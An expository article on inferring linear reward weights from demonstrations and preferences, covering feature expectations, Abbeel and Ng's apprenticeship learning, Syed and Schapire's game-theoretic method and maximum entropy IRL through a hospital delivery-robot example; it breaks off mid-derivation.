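# Inferring Linear Reward Weights from Demonstrations and Preferences

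## Rewards as weighted sums of features

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out what someone is trying to achieve from how they act. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, which scores each situation with a number, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In the inverse problem, a learner is given a person's behaviour, or told which of two behaviours the person prefers, and has to find a reward function that accounts for it. Because far too many reward functions would fit, much of the field assumes a simple form, in which the reward is a weighted sum of measurable features of the situation, such as speed or distance to the nearest person. Someone lists the features, and the learner has to find one weight for each.

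### Why people infer weights instead of writing them down

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivated the approach with highway driving. A driver balances several aims, such as keeping a good following distance, staying away from the curb and pedestrians, maintaining a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly favouring the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. To specify a reward function, a designer would have to put an exact weight on each one. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but do not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". They add in a footnote that the true reward may be easy to state in English, perhaps as "personal happiness", but it is hard to write happiness as a function of the states that a learning algorithm works with. They report that in practice engineers adjust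 the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that applied reinforcement learning to driving. Thirteen of them included terms that reward a manner of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, instead of an outcome. One publication penalised lane changes, although a car should sometimes change lanes to move away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

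Those mistakes concern the choice of features as much as the weights. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) studied the choice of weights alone. They gave 11 reinforcement learning practitioners the eight features of Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task, and asked them to set the weights to match an expert's preferences about landings. Five participants could check only the total reward their weights gave each recorded landing. They adjusted the weights 50 times on average, and agents trained on their final weights touched down on the pad in 20% of attempts. The other six also saw a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences. They made 44 adjustments on average, and their agents touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts.

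The percentages are rough because the groups were small (the standard errors are 20 and 18 points). Still, most of the unaided participants failed, even though they had advanced degrees and were given a suitable list of features. The expert had instead watched 148 pairs of clips and picked the better landing in each. People seem to find it much easier to show or recognise good behaviour than to put numbers on it, and methods that infer weights rely on this.

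### The delivery robot

Suppose a robot carries parcels along hospital corridors. The standard formal model of this task is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states (where the robot is, where the people are), a set of actions (go forward, turn, wait), and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state given the current state and action. "Markov" means that these chances don't depend on anything earlier. The model also has a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a reward function R, which the learner doesn't have in the inverse problem.

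A policy π is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value is the expected total of discounted reward when the robot follows it from the start:

```
V(π) = E[ R(s₀) + γ R(s₁) + γ² R(s₂) + … ]
```

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now.

A feature map φ turns each state into a short list of numbers. The robot has two features, time saved and distance kept from the nearest person, both scaled to run from 0 to 1. A state in which it hurries along while brushing past a visitor has φ(s) = (1, 0). A weight vector w = (w₁, w₂) says how much each feature adds to the reward, and a negative weight makes the feature a cost. The linear reward is then

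```
R(s) = w · φ(s) = w₁ φ₁(s) + w₂ φ₂(s)
```

Abbeel and Ng use the same scaling and require the absolute values of the weights to sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. The features can also depend on both the state and the action.

Linearity rules out no reward functions if one may choose the features freely. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that one of the features could be the reward itself. Abbeel and Ng make a similar point with a separate feature for every state-action pair. That freedom is not much use to a learner, though, since a weight that applies to one state gives no information about states the person never visited. Linearity becomes a restriction when someone fixes a short list of features. The residual is the part of the person's true reward that no weighted sum of the listed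 features can reproduce.

### Value equals w · μ

Linear rewards are convenient because the value of a policy splits into a part that depends on behaviour and a part that depends on what the person cares about:

```
V(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ) ]
     = E[ Σ γᵗ w · φ(sₜ) ]
     = w · E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ) ]
     = w · μ(π)
```

The first line defines value, and the second substitutes the linear reward. The third moves w outside the expectation, which is valid because w is the same at every time step and in every run, and because the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations. The remaining expectation is μ(π), the policy's feature expectations, which give the expected discounted total of each feature.

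Suppose the robot passes through three states with features (1, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0, 1), after which both features stay at zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the discounted total of time saved is 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, and that of distance is 0.45 + 0.81 = 1.26. With w = (0.7, 0.3), the trip's discounted reward is 0.7 × 1.9 + 0.3 × 1.26 = 1.708. The rewards of the individual states are 0.7, 0.85 and 0.3, and discounting and adding them gives the same total, 0.7 + 0.765 + 0.243 = 1.708.

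Two policies with equal feature expectations therefore have equal value under every w, including the person's own w, which the learner does not know. Conversely, if two policies differ in the expected total of some feature, they have different values under the weight vector with 1 on that feature and 0 elsewhere. So a policy's value under a linear reward depends only on its feature expectations. Which corridor the robot took, or whether it kept its distance steadily or in bursts, matters only through the two discounted totals. Abbeel and Ng built their apprenticeship learning algorithm on this fact. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) still derive inverse reinforcement learning from the same identity in the robotics textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*.

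### Four policies, and mixtures of them

Let the discount factor be 0.9. A feature that stays at its maximum of 1 forever has a discounted total of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so 10 is the ceiling for either feature. The robot has four policies available:

| Policy | What the robot does | μ | Value, w = (0.7, 0.3) | Value, w = (0.3, 0.7) | Value, w = (−0.5, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hurries straight through the crowd | (10, 0) | 7 | 3 | −5 |
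| B | Keeps well clear of everyone and saves no time | (0, 10) | 3 | 7 | −5 |
| C | Saves some time and keeps some distance | (4, 4) | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| D | Stands in a busy doorway | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A is best for a person who cares mostly about time, and B is best for one who cares mostly about distance. With equal weights of 0.5, A and B tie at 5, ahead of C at 4. The last column describes someone who wants the robot to be slow and in the way. This preference is unusual but mathematically valid, and it makes D the best policy.

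The robot can also choose among its policies at random. Suppose it tosses a biased coin at the start of each run, follows π₁ throughout the run with probability λ, and otherwise follows π₂ throughout. A fraction λ of runs then has the expected totals μ(π₁) and the rest have μ(π₂), so the mixture has feature expectations

```
μ(mixture) = λ μ(π₁) + (1 − λ) μ(π₂)
```

The same holds for any number of policies, with their probabilities as the weights of the average. The robot must toss the coin only once per run. If it tossed again at every step, it could reach states that neither policy would reach alone, and the formula would generally fail.

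An even mixture of A and B has feature expectations (5, 5), higher than C on both features, although no single run need look anything like (5, 5). A mixture of 40% A, 40% B and 20% D has feature expectations (4, 4), so by the identity above it is worth the same as C under every weight vector. C therefore never ranks first alone, because its value is a weighted average of the values of A, B and D and cannot exceed the largest of them. It ties for first only when both weights are zero. Yet hospital staff would notice the difference between a steadily moderate robot and one that barges through the crowd on two days out of five and blocks a doorway on another. Someone who prefers C for its moderation has a preference that no weights on these two features can express.

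### Successor features and the Bradley–Terry model

Feature expectations describe a policy from the start of a run, but a learner often needs the same information from a later point, such as when a robot at a junction turns left and then follows policy π. The successor features ψ^π(s, a) provide it. They are the expected discounted total of each feature when the robot starts in state s, takes action a, and follows π from then on. The derivation above still applies, so the value of taking that action is ψ^π(s, a) · w, and averaging ψ over the starting states and the policy's first actions gives μ(π). Barreto and colleagues developed successor features for agents whose goals change while their surroundings do not. They give the example of an animal that values food and water differently as it grows hungry or thirsty. This changes w but not ψ, so re-evaluating an old policy takes only one new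 dot product per action. Successor features equal the current features plus γ times the expected successor features at the next step, so ordinary reinforcement learning methods can estimate them by treating each feature as a reward.

When the evidence consists of a person's choices between pairs of trajectories, the learner needs a rule that links reward to answers, and the rule has to allow for mistakes, since people waver when two options are close. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring trajectory 1 a logistic function of the difference in total reward:

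```
P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))
```

With a linear reward, the difference R₁ − R₂ is w times the difference in the feature totals of the two trajectories. If w = (0.7, 0.3) and the trajectories have totals (10, 0) and (4, 4), their rewards are 7 and 4, and the model predicts that the person picks the first about 95% of the time. This would fall to 62% if the rewards differed by 0.5, and to 50% if they were equal. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the model's assumptions, which real preferences often violate: preferences never form a cycle, a single number determines them, only the difference in reward matters, and answers don't depend on one another or on who gives them.

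### Copying, recovering weights and capturing intent

Suppose a porter steers the delivery robot by hand for a week and a learner receives the recordings. People working on this problem can mean quite different things by success, and a method can succeed in one sense but fail in the others.

One aim is to copy the porter's behaviour. Behavioural cloning does this directly, treating the recordings as labelled examples and fitting a map from states to actions without any reward. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate its weakness with a robot that learns to drive across a city. A clone can learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has little guidance at one the expert never visited. A learner that has inferred the expert's preference for high speed limits and few stop signs can plan a route through streets it has never seen. Cloning can still be the better choice. In *An Algorithmic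 Perspective on Imitation Learning*, Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues (2018) advise asking which description of the behaviour is the most compact. Often it is the direct map, but for deliberate, long-range planning it may be the reward. Abbeel and Ng note that all of reinforcement learning presupposes that the reward is "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task".

A robot can copy the porter without recovering the porter's weights. Abbeel and Ng state that their performance guarantee depends on matching the expert's feature expectations and that their algorithm may never find the expert's reward. If the porter demonstrates A from the four policies, the weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.1) both explain that choice, and a robot that optimises either will copy the porter perfectly in this hospital. But in a building where the options are (10, 0) and (8, 5), the two sets of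 weights favour different options. The first option wins by 9 to 7.7 under (0.9, 0.1), while the second wins by 7.1 to 7 under (0.7, 0.3).

A learner could find the right weight on distance for the corridors without capturing what the porter meant. Perhaps the porter keeps away from people to avoid startling patients, and distance is only a proxy for that. The robot could then still rattle past a sleeping patient's door, because neither feature measures noise. The same weight could also make the robot back away from a nurse who is reaching for the parcel. Comparing the learned weights with the porter's true weights would not settle whether the learner has understood, because if the porter's reward has a residual, there are no true weights on these two features.

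## Matching the expert's feature expectations

Any one policy is the best choice under many different rewards, and early work on the inverse problem tried to pick one of them. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, began by working out exactly which rewards qualify. Relabel the actions so that the expert takes action a₁ in every state. Let P₁ be the matrix of transition probabilities for a₁, Pₐ the matrix for some other action a, and R the list of rewards, one per state. The expert's policy is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

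```
(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0     in every state
```

The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state under the expert's policy. The condition therefore means that deviating for one step and then returning to the expert's policy never leads to higher-value states on average.

A reward of zero everywhere passes this test, because it makes all policies equally good. Ng and Russell therefore needed further criteria for choosing among rewards, which The Gradient's *Learning from humans* describes. They preferred rewards that leave the widest gap between the expert's action and the next best one, within a cap on the size of the reward. They also preferred small rewards that are zero in most states. Linear programming finds the reward that best meets these criteria efficiently. When they had only recorded trajectories, they assumed a linear reward and looked for weights under which the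 expert outperforms every policy generated so far. They then generated the best policy for those weights, added it to the list, and repeated the process.

The tie-breakers are sensible, but nothing in the expert's behaviour supports them. Abbeel and Ng kept the alternation but stopped trying to find the right weights. Their algorithm looks for a policy worth about as much as the expert's, whatever the weights are.

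### From demonstrations to a bound on value

The learner has the features, the transition probabilities and m recorded trajectories of the expert. It estimates the expert's feature expectations μ_E by adding up the discounted features along each trajectory and averaging over trajectories:

```
μ̂_E = (1/m) Σᵢ Σₜ γᵗ φ(sₜ⁽ⁱ⁾)
```

Recorded demonstrations are finite, but discounting limits the error this causes. Cutting off the sum after H steps changes each feature expectation by at most γᴴ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.9, 44 steps are enough to keep this error below 0.1.

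Now suppose the learner finds a policy π̃ whose feature expectations lie within a straight-line distance ε of the expert's. Take any weight vector whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Then

```
|V(π̃) − V(π_E)| = |w · (μ(π̃) − μ_E)|
                 ≤ ‖w‖₂ ‖μ(π̃) − μ_E‖₂
                 ≤ 1 · ε
```

The second line follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which a dot product never exceeds the product of the two vectors' lengths. The third line holds because the length of w is at most the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The argument doesn't depend on which w is chosen, so the bound holds for every allowed w. If the delivery robot's feature expectations are (4.5, 3.5) and the expert's are (4, 4), the distance between them is about 0.71, and their values can't differ by more than that under any allowed weights. With weights (0.7, 0.3), the values are 4.2 and 4, a difference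 of 0.2.

Gammelli and colleagues require the two sets of feature expectations to be close from every starting state. Abbeel and Ng only require them to be close on average over starting states, so a robot could meet their condition while being too hasty when it starts in one ward and too cautious when it starts in another.

### The max-margin and projection methods

Abbeel and Ng gave two versions of the algorithm. The max-margin version runs as follows:

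1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Among weight vectors of length at most 1, find the one under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t.
3. If t ≤ ε, stop.
4. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for the reward w · φ(s).
5. Compute that policy's feature expectations, add it to the list and go back to step 2.

Step 2 solves

```
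t = max over ‖w‖₂ ≤ 1 of  min over j of  w · (μ_E − μ⁽ʲ⁾)
```

A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two groups of points by the widest possible gap, solves the same problem. One group is the expert's single point, and the other is the points for the learner's policies so far. The alignment post *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* therefore treats the so-called reward function as a classifier that distinguishes the expert from the learner. Reinforcement learning then searches for a policy that the classifier places on the expert's side. On this reading, there is little reason to expect the weights to resemble what the expert cares about.

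When the loop stops, every w has at least one policy on the list that performs within ε of the expert. But different weight vectors may need different policies, and the learner doesn't know the true w. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to choose a policy. The designer can look through the policies and pick an acceptable one, and with k features never has to look at more than k + 1 of them. Or the learner can follow the mixture of policies whose feature expectations come closest to the expert's. Its feature expectations are within ε of the expert's, so the Cauchy–Schwarz bound applies to it for every w.

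The projection version does not use the support vector machine. It tracks one point μ̄, the feature expectations of the current mixture, and sets the weights to w = μ_E − μ̄, the mixture's shortfall on each feature. After reinforcement learning finds the best policy for those weights, the learner moves μ̄ to the point closest to μ_E on the line from μ̄ to the new policy's feature expectations.

### A run on the delivery robot

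The four policies from before are A at (10, 0), B at (0, 10), C at (4, 4) and D at (0, 0). The porter demonstrates C, so the expert's point is (4, 4). The robot starts from D, standing in the doorway, at a distance of √32 ≈ 5.66 from the expert's point.

| Round | Weights w | Best policy for w | Mixture μ̄ afterwards | Distance to expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | (0, 0) | 5.66 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | A (tied with B) | (4, 0) | 4.00 |
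| 2 | (0, 4) | B | (2.62, 3.45) | 1.49 |
| 3 | (1.38, 0.55) | A | (3.54, 3.02) | 1.08 |

In round 1 the robot falls equally short on both features, so A and B tie. If the planner returns A, the nearest point to (4, 4) on the line from D to A is (4, 0), which means following A on 40% of runs and D on the rest. Time saved now matches the porter's exactly and the whole shortfall is in distance, so round 2 puts all the weight on distance and the planner returns B. Mixing in B reduces A's share, which leaves the robot short of time saved again, so the planner returns A in round 3. After that round, the mixture is about 35% A, 30% B and 34% D.

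The robot never runs policy C, although the porter demonstrated exactly that policy. Reinforcement learning returns only policies that are best for some reward weights, and no weights make C the only best policy.

We can't infer the porter's preferences from these weights. They go from equal, to distance only, to two and a half times as much on time as on distance. The next round's would be (0.46, 0.98), about twice as much on distance as on time. The weights reflect the current gap between the mixture's feature expectations and the porter's, so they shrink towards zero as the mixture improves. No weights except (0, 0) make the porter's behaviour optimal, so the weights have no nonzero solution to converge to.

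The max-margin version needs fewer policies. It also adds A and then B, but it can reweight all the policies on its list at once. The point (4, 4) lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and D, so no weight vector separates the porter from the list. The margin is therefore zero, and the algorithm stops with a mixture of 40% A, 40% B and 20% D. The projection version can only blend each new policy into the old mixture, whose internal proportions stay fixed, so it reduces D's excess share slowly.

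Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, traced this slowness to the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 procedure for minimising a convex function over a convex set. They showed that the projection version is an instance of this method. The set here consists of all feature expectations that mixtures of policies can reach. It can have as many corners as there are deterministic policies, and that number grows exponentially with the number of states. Frank–Wolfe doesn't have to list the corners, because each round of reinforcement learning finds the corner required for that step.

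The known remedy is an "away step", which reduces the share of a policy already in the mixture when that brings the mixture closer to the target faster than adding a new policy would. For the robot, a fourth ordinary round with B brings the distance to 0.85. In the fifth round, an away step from D would cut its share of runs from 31% to 20% and bring the distance down to 0.31. Without away steps, the method would use A again and reach only 0.70. Zahavy and colleagues tested both versions on a 5 by 5 grid and a driving simulator, averaging over ten runs each. The version with away steps came closer to the expert for the same number of rounds.

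### How many rounds and how many demonstrations

Abbeel and Ng proved that both versions stop after at most

```
n = O( k / ((1 − γ)² ε²) · log( k / ((1 − γ) ε) ) )
```

rounds. The proof rests on how much a single projection gains. The new policy is optimal for the weights μ_E − μ̄, so under those weights it is worth at least as much as the expert's. Geometrically, its point lies level with the expert or beyond, as seen from μ̄. In the worst case it is exactly level and off to one side at some distance L. Then μ̄, the expert and the new policy form a right-angled triangle with short sides d and L, where d is the current distance to the expert. The new distance is the height of that triangle over its longest side:

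```
new distance = d · L / √(L² + d²)
```

Each feature total lies between 0 and 1/(1 − γ), so L is at most √k/(1 − γ). While d is above ε, every round therefore shrinks the distance by at least a fixed factor, and the theorem gives the number of rounds needed to reach ε at that rate. More features or a longer horizon allow the new policy to be further to the side, which reduces the gain per round.

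The guarantee is very loose. For the robot, with two features, γ = 0.9 and a tolerance of 1, the formula in the proof gives a limit of about 1,060 rounds, while the run above needs four. Zahavy and colleagues removed the logarithm from the bound and showed that with away steps the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). But that rate contains a constant that depends on the shape of the set of reachable feature expectations, and they left open how to bound it for a given environment.

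The stated theorem also assumes that reinforcement learning returns the best policy in every round. *Quantum Algorithm for Apprenticeship Learning* (Ambainis and Lim, 2025) analyses the case where each policy is only optimal to within some error ε_RL. The ε² in the bound becomes ε² − ε_RL, so the planner has to be much more accurate than the final result. For example, a tolerance of 0.1 requires a planning error below 0.01. Their quantum version speeds up each round when there are many features or actions, but its running time rises far more steeply than the classical version's as ε shrinks. *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization* (2016) points out that in large environments, most of the computation goes into running reinforcement learning in every round. Later methods that match features by policy gradient try to avoid this.

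Abbeel and Ng's other theorem concerns the demonstrations. To come within ε of the expert with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have

```
m ≥ 2k / (ε (1 − γ))² · log(2k / δ)
```

trajectories. This is a statement about averages. Hoeffding's inequality bounds how far the average of m independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from its expected value, and the learner needs all k averages to be accurate together. Abbeel and Ng spend half of the tolerance on this estimation error and half on the algorithm's own mismatch. To halve ε, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations. The number of states doesn't appear at all. As Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note, neither the size of the state space nor the complexity of the expert's policy affects how much the expert has to show. That is the main statistical argument for this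 method over copying actions state by state.

The formula still requires many demonstrations, about 1,750 with two features, γ = 0.9, a tolerance of 1 and 95% confidence. Later analysis removed the leading factor of k, the number of features. Because the absolute values of the weights sum to at most 1, the error in value can't exceed the largest error on any single feature, so the analysis doesn't need to bound the straight-line distance. The newer bound has a larger constant, so it requires fewer demonstrations only when there are more than nine features.

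Both theorems assume that the reward is linear in the features. Abbeel and Ng remark that if it isn't, the loss grows only in proportion to the residual, the part of the reward that the linear function doesn't capture.

### The gridworld experiment

Abbeel and Ng first tested the algorithm on grids of 128 by 128 cells, divided into 64 square regions of 16 by 16. The agent could try to move in any of the four compass directions, but 30% of moves failed and sent it in a random direction. Each region had one feature, which marked whether the agent was in it. About a tenth of the regions had a positive reward of random size, and the rest had none. The expert followed the optimal policy.

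When the expert's feature expectations were known exactly, the two versions converged at similar speeds over 40 runs, and the projection version did slightly better. The other version did better in the robot example, where four policies and two features make rebalancing unusually effective.

Abbeel and Ng then varied the number of demonstrations and compared the algorithm with three ways of copying the expert directly. The first repeated the expert's action in each cell the expert had visited and moved at random elsewhere. The other two learned a single rule for each region, either to take the expert's most frequent action or to choose actions at random in the expert's proportions. The apprenticeship algorithm performed nearly as well as the expert after a few demonstrations, far fewer than the cell-by-cell method needed. The two regional methods never reached that level, because one rule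 for 256 cells is too coarse. The apprenticeship algorithm needed even fewer demonstrations when it was also given the regions that had any reward.

The comparison favours the apprentice in several ways. It was given the transition probabilities, which the copying methods did not use. The true reward was exactly a weighted sum of the apprentice's features. Its score was the value of the best policy on its list, and picking that policy requires knowing the true reward. The result is good evidence that a short list of correct features reduces the number of demonstrations needed, but weaker evidence about what happens when a designer has to guess the features.

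### Five driving styles

The other experiment used a simulated highway. The car travelled at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the other traffic, and could steer to any of three lanes or drive on the verge on either side. Fifteen features recorded which of these five positions the car was in and how far away the nearest car in its lane was. One of the authors drove for two minutes in each of five styles:

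- *Nice*: avoid collisions above all, then prefer the right lane to the middle, the middle to the left, and any lane to the verge.
- *Nasty*: hit as many cars as possible.
- *Right lane nice*: stay in the right lane, but go off-road to avoid hitting cars there.
- *Right lane nasty*: drive off-road on the right, but return to the road to hit cars in the right lane.
- *Middle lane*: stay in the middle and ignore all other cars, crashing into those in the way.

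For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran the algorithm for 30 rounds, looked through the resulting policies and selected one. They report that the selected policy reproduced the style in every case. The table gives three of the features, with the expert's feature expectation before the slash and the learned policy's after it. The figures for the five positions add up to 1, so they can be read as shares of driving time.

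| Style | Collision | Weight | Right lane | Weight | Off-road right | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.077 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.032 | 0.07 / 0.08 | −0.004 |
| Nasty | 0.12 / 0.13 | 0.234 | 0.47 / 0.58 | 0.058 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.006 |
| Right lane nice | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.106 | 0.71 / 0.74 | 0.093 | 0.29 / 0.26 | 0.008 |
| Right lane nasty | 0.06 / 0.06 | 0.108 | 0.29 / 0.27 | 0.059 | 0.71 / 0.73 | 0.056 |
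| Middle lane | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.510 | 0.00 / 0.00 | −0.015 |

The feature expectations match well. The match is loosest for the nasty driver, who spent equal time in the middle and right lanes while the learned car favoured the right. Abbeel and Ng had no true reward with which to score the policies, so their claim of success rests on watching the policies drive and on figures like these. The method also worked from one two-minute drive, although with 15 features the theorem requires more than 100 separate demonstrations to guarantee anything useful.

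Abbeel and Ng say that the learned weights generally make intuitive sense, but they also warn that "our theory makes no guarantee about any set of weights w found". Collisions have a negative weight for both nice drivers and a positive weight for both nasty ones, as expected. Other weights fit the intended driving styles less well. The right-lane nasty driver was supposed to stay off-road except when hitting cars, and spent 71% of the time off-road, yet the right lane has a slightly higher weight than the verge. The middle-lane driver was indifferent to other cars, but the learned weight on collisions is slightly positive, which taken literally means a mild preference for crashing. The distance features that the table leaves out may explain some of this. Even if they do, each row shows the weights that happened to generate the selected policy, and an earlier or later round could have produced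 a similar policy from different weights. *Maximum-entropy inference*, which came later, at least gives a principled reason for choosing one weight vector over another.

### A game against the unknown weights

A policy that matches the expert's feature expectations performs about as well as the expert, so an apprentice that learns from a poor expert will also perform poorly. Syed and Schapire (2007) objected to this limitation in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*.

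They proposed to use something the designer often knows already, namely whether each feature is good or bad. After flipping the bad ones, all weights are nonnegative, and Syed and Schapire scale them to sum to 1. They then treat the problem as a game. The apprentice chooses a mixture of policies ψ, an opponent chooses the weights that make the apprentice look worst relative to the expert, and the apprentice prepares for that opponent:

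```
v* = max over ψ of  min over w of  [ w · μ(ψ) − w · μ_E ]
```

Because the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, the opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature where the apprentice compares worst with the expert. The apprentice therefore tries to make its worst comparison as good as possible, and the resulting value is v*. This value is never negative, because by von Neumann's minimax theorem it would be the same if the opponent had to commit to its weights first, and for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. It is positive whenever some mixture of policies beats the expert on every feature.

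The delivery robot has such a mixture. An even mix of A and B reaches (5, 5), which exceeds a porter at (4, 4) by 1 on both features, so v* = 1. Under any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the robot's value is 5 and the porter's is 4. The projection method would instead match the porter's (4, 4) by having the robot stand in a doorway on a fifth of its runs. Staff would lose time and distance that the robot could have given them.

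Syed and Schapire find the mixture with a multiplicative weights algorithm. All features start with equal weight. In each round, the learner finds the best policy for the current weights and compares its feature expectations with the expert's. It then lowers the weight of every feature, more so where the policy did well, and rescales the weights, which shifts weight to the features where the policy lagged. For the robot, A and B tie under equal weights, so suppose the learner picks A. A is 6 ahead of the porter on time and 4 behind on distance, so weight shifts to distance and the learner picks B in the next round. B is 6 ahead on distance and 4 behind on time, which makes the weights equal again. Every two rounds therefore produce one A and one B, and the final answer, an even mix over all rounds, has feature expectations of exactly (5, 5).

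The number of rounds grows with ln k instead of k ln k, which matters when there are many features. Zahavy and colleagues note that the algorithm's dependence on the tolerance ε can't be better than 1/ε², and away steps are faster in this respect. Syed and Schapire also sketched a method for when the transition probabilities are unknown. The learner estimates them for moves the expert made often and treats every other move as leading to a dead end, so it stays close to what the expert demonstrated.

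A mixture of policies is awkward to deploy. *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) shows how to solve the game with a single linear program that returns one ordinary policy. In the paper's experiments, this was up to two orders of magnitude faster than existing methods. Any mixture can be replaced by a single ordinary policy with the same feature expectations. In each state, that policy chooses each action with probability equal to the action's share of the mixture's discounted visits to that state.

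Syed and Schapire compared their game-theoretic algorithm with the projection method on another simulated highway, with features that marked speed as good and collisions and driving on the grass as bad. One expert drove as fast as possible, ignoring collisions, and had 1.1 of them per second. The projection method's apprentice matched that rate exactly, while the game-theoretic apprentice drove just as fast but had 0.5 collisions per second. A "bad" expert drove slowly, tried to hit cars and went off the road. The projection method's apprentice reproduced this behavior, with 2.23 collisions per second, while the game-theoretic apprentice drove at medium speed, had no collisions and never left the road.

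The apprentice drove the same way when Syed and Schapire gave it no expert. That version of the algorithm sets μ_E to zero, so it maximizes the policy's worst-case value rather than its worst-case advantage over an expert. The improvement over the bad expert therefore came from the signs the designers had assigned to the features, and the demonstrations seem to have added nothing. This is desirable if the driver was incompetent. But the nasty driver in Abbeel and Ng's experiment hit cars on purpose, and an apprentice with fixed signs would have corrected that style instead of learning it. An incompetent driver and one with unusual aims can look the same from the recordings alone.

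Signs can also be wrong in ordinary cases, as with the nurse who reaches for the delivery robot's parcel. Syed and Schapire suggest that a designer who is unsure about a feature should include both it and its negative. Any gain on one is then an equal loss on the other, and the opponent can put its weight on the loss. If the designer does this for every feature, v* falls to zero and the apprentice goes back to imitating the expert.

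## How far demonstrations determine the weights

Abbeel and Ng's guarantee holds whatever the expert's weights are, so their learner doesn't need to find them. Inferring what the porter cares about does require finding the weights, but many weight vectors usually fit the porter's behaviour. The feasible weights are all the weight vectors consistent with the demonstrations seen so far.

### What one choice rules out

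Suppose the porter demonstrates policy A, with feature expectations (10, 0), and the learner assumes that no available policy suits the porter better. Then A must be worth at least as much as each alternative:

```
A against B:   10w₁ ≥ 10w₂          so  w₁ ≥ w₂
A against D:   10w₁ ≥ 0             so  w₁ ≥ 0
A against C:   10w₁ ≥ 4w₁ + 4w₂     (already implied by the other two)
```

With w₁ on the horizontal axis and w₂ on the vertical axis, the feasible weight vectors span 135 of the 360 degrees of possible directions, from straight down to the upper-right diagonal. The zero vector is also feasible. The feasible set includes (0.7, 0.3), but also (0.5, −0.5), which describes someone who wants the robot to crowd people. More demonstrations of A would not narrow the set, because each one imposes the same inequalities.

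A demonstration in a different building can narrow the fan further. If the options are (10, 0) and (8, 5) and the porter picks (8, 5), then w₂ must be at least 0.4w₁. The fan shrinks to about 23 degrees, and both weights must be positive. If the porter picks (10, 0) instead, about 112 degrees remain. How much the learner finds out depends on which options the porter happens to face, which is one reason to ask the porter well-chosen questions as well.

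### Scale and potential shaping

Some of this ambiguity makes no difference to the task. Doubling w doubles the value of every policy and leaves their order unchanged, which is why the fan measures only directions. Another harmless change is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell described in 1999. It picks any function Φ of the state and adds its discounted change to the reward:

```
R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)
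```

Over a whole run, the added terms sum to −Φ(s₀) + γΦ(s₁) − γΦ(s₁) + γ²Φ(s₂) − …, where everything cancels except −Φ(s₀). The robot can't change where it starts, so the added terms change every policy's total by the same amount. For example, let Φ be 1 inside a ward and 0 elsewhere, with γ = 0.9. The robot earns 0.9 for entering the ward, loses 0.1 for each step it stays, and loses 1 for leaving. A visit adds nothing to the discounted total, although someone reading the reward might think the designer valued being in wards.

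*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) lists every change to a reward function that keeps all policies in the same order. The changes are scaling, shaping, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's expected reward. None of these turns the weights (0.7, 0.3) into (0.5, −0.5). Both sets of weights make A the best policy, but B is worth 3 under the first and −5 under the second.

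### Maximum entropy

Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pointed out that feature matching does not determine the weights, and does not determine the behaviour either, because many mixtures of policies have the same feature expectations. Among the probability distributions over paths that match the expert's feature totals, they proposed choosing the one with the highest entropy, which is the most spread out. Any other matching distribution would favour some paths without support from the demonstrations.

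Suppose that actions have certain outcomes. Let f(ζ) be the feature totals along a path ζ, and f̂ the expert's average totals. The learner maximises the entropy −Σ p(ζ) log p(ζ), while requiring the probabilities to sum to 1 and the expected totals to equal f̂. The standard method attaches a multiplier to each requirement, here λ for the sum and w for the features, and sets the derivative with respect to each p(ζ) to zero:

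```
−log p(ζ) − 1 + w · f(ζ) + λ = 0

p(ζ) = exp(w · f(ζ)) / Z(w)
```

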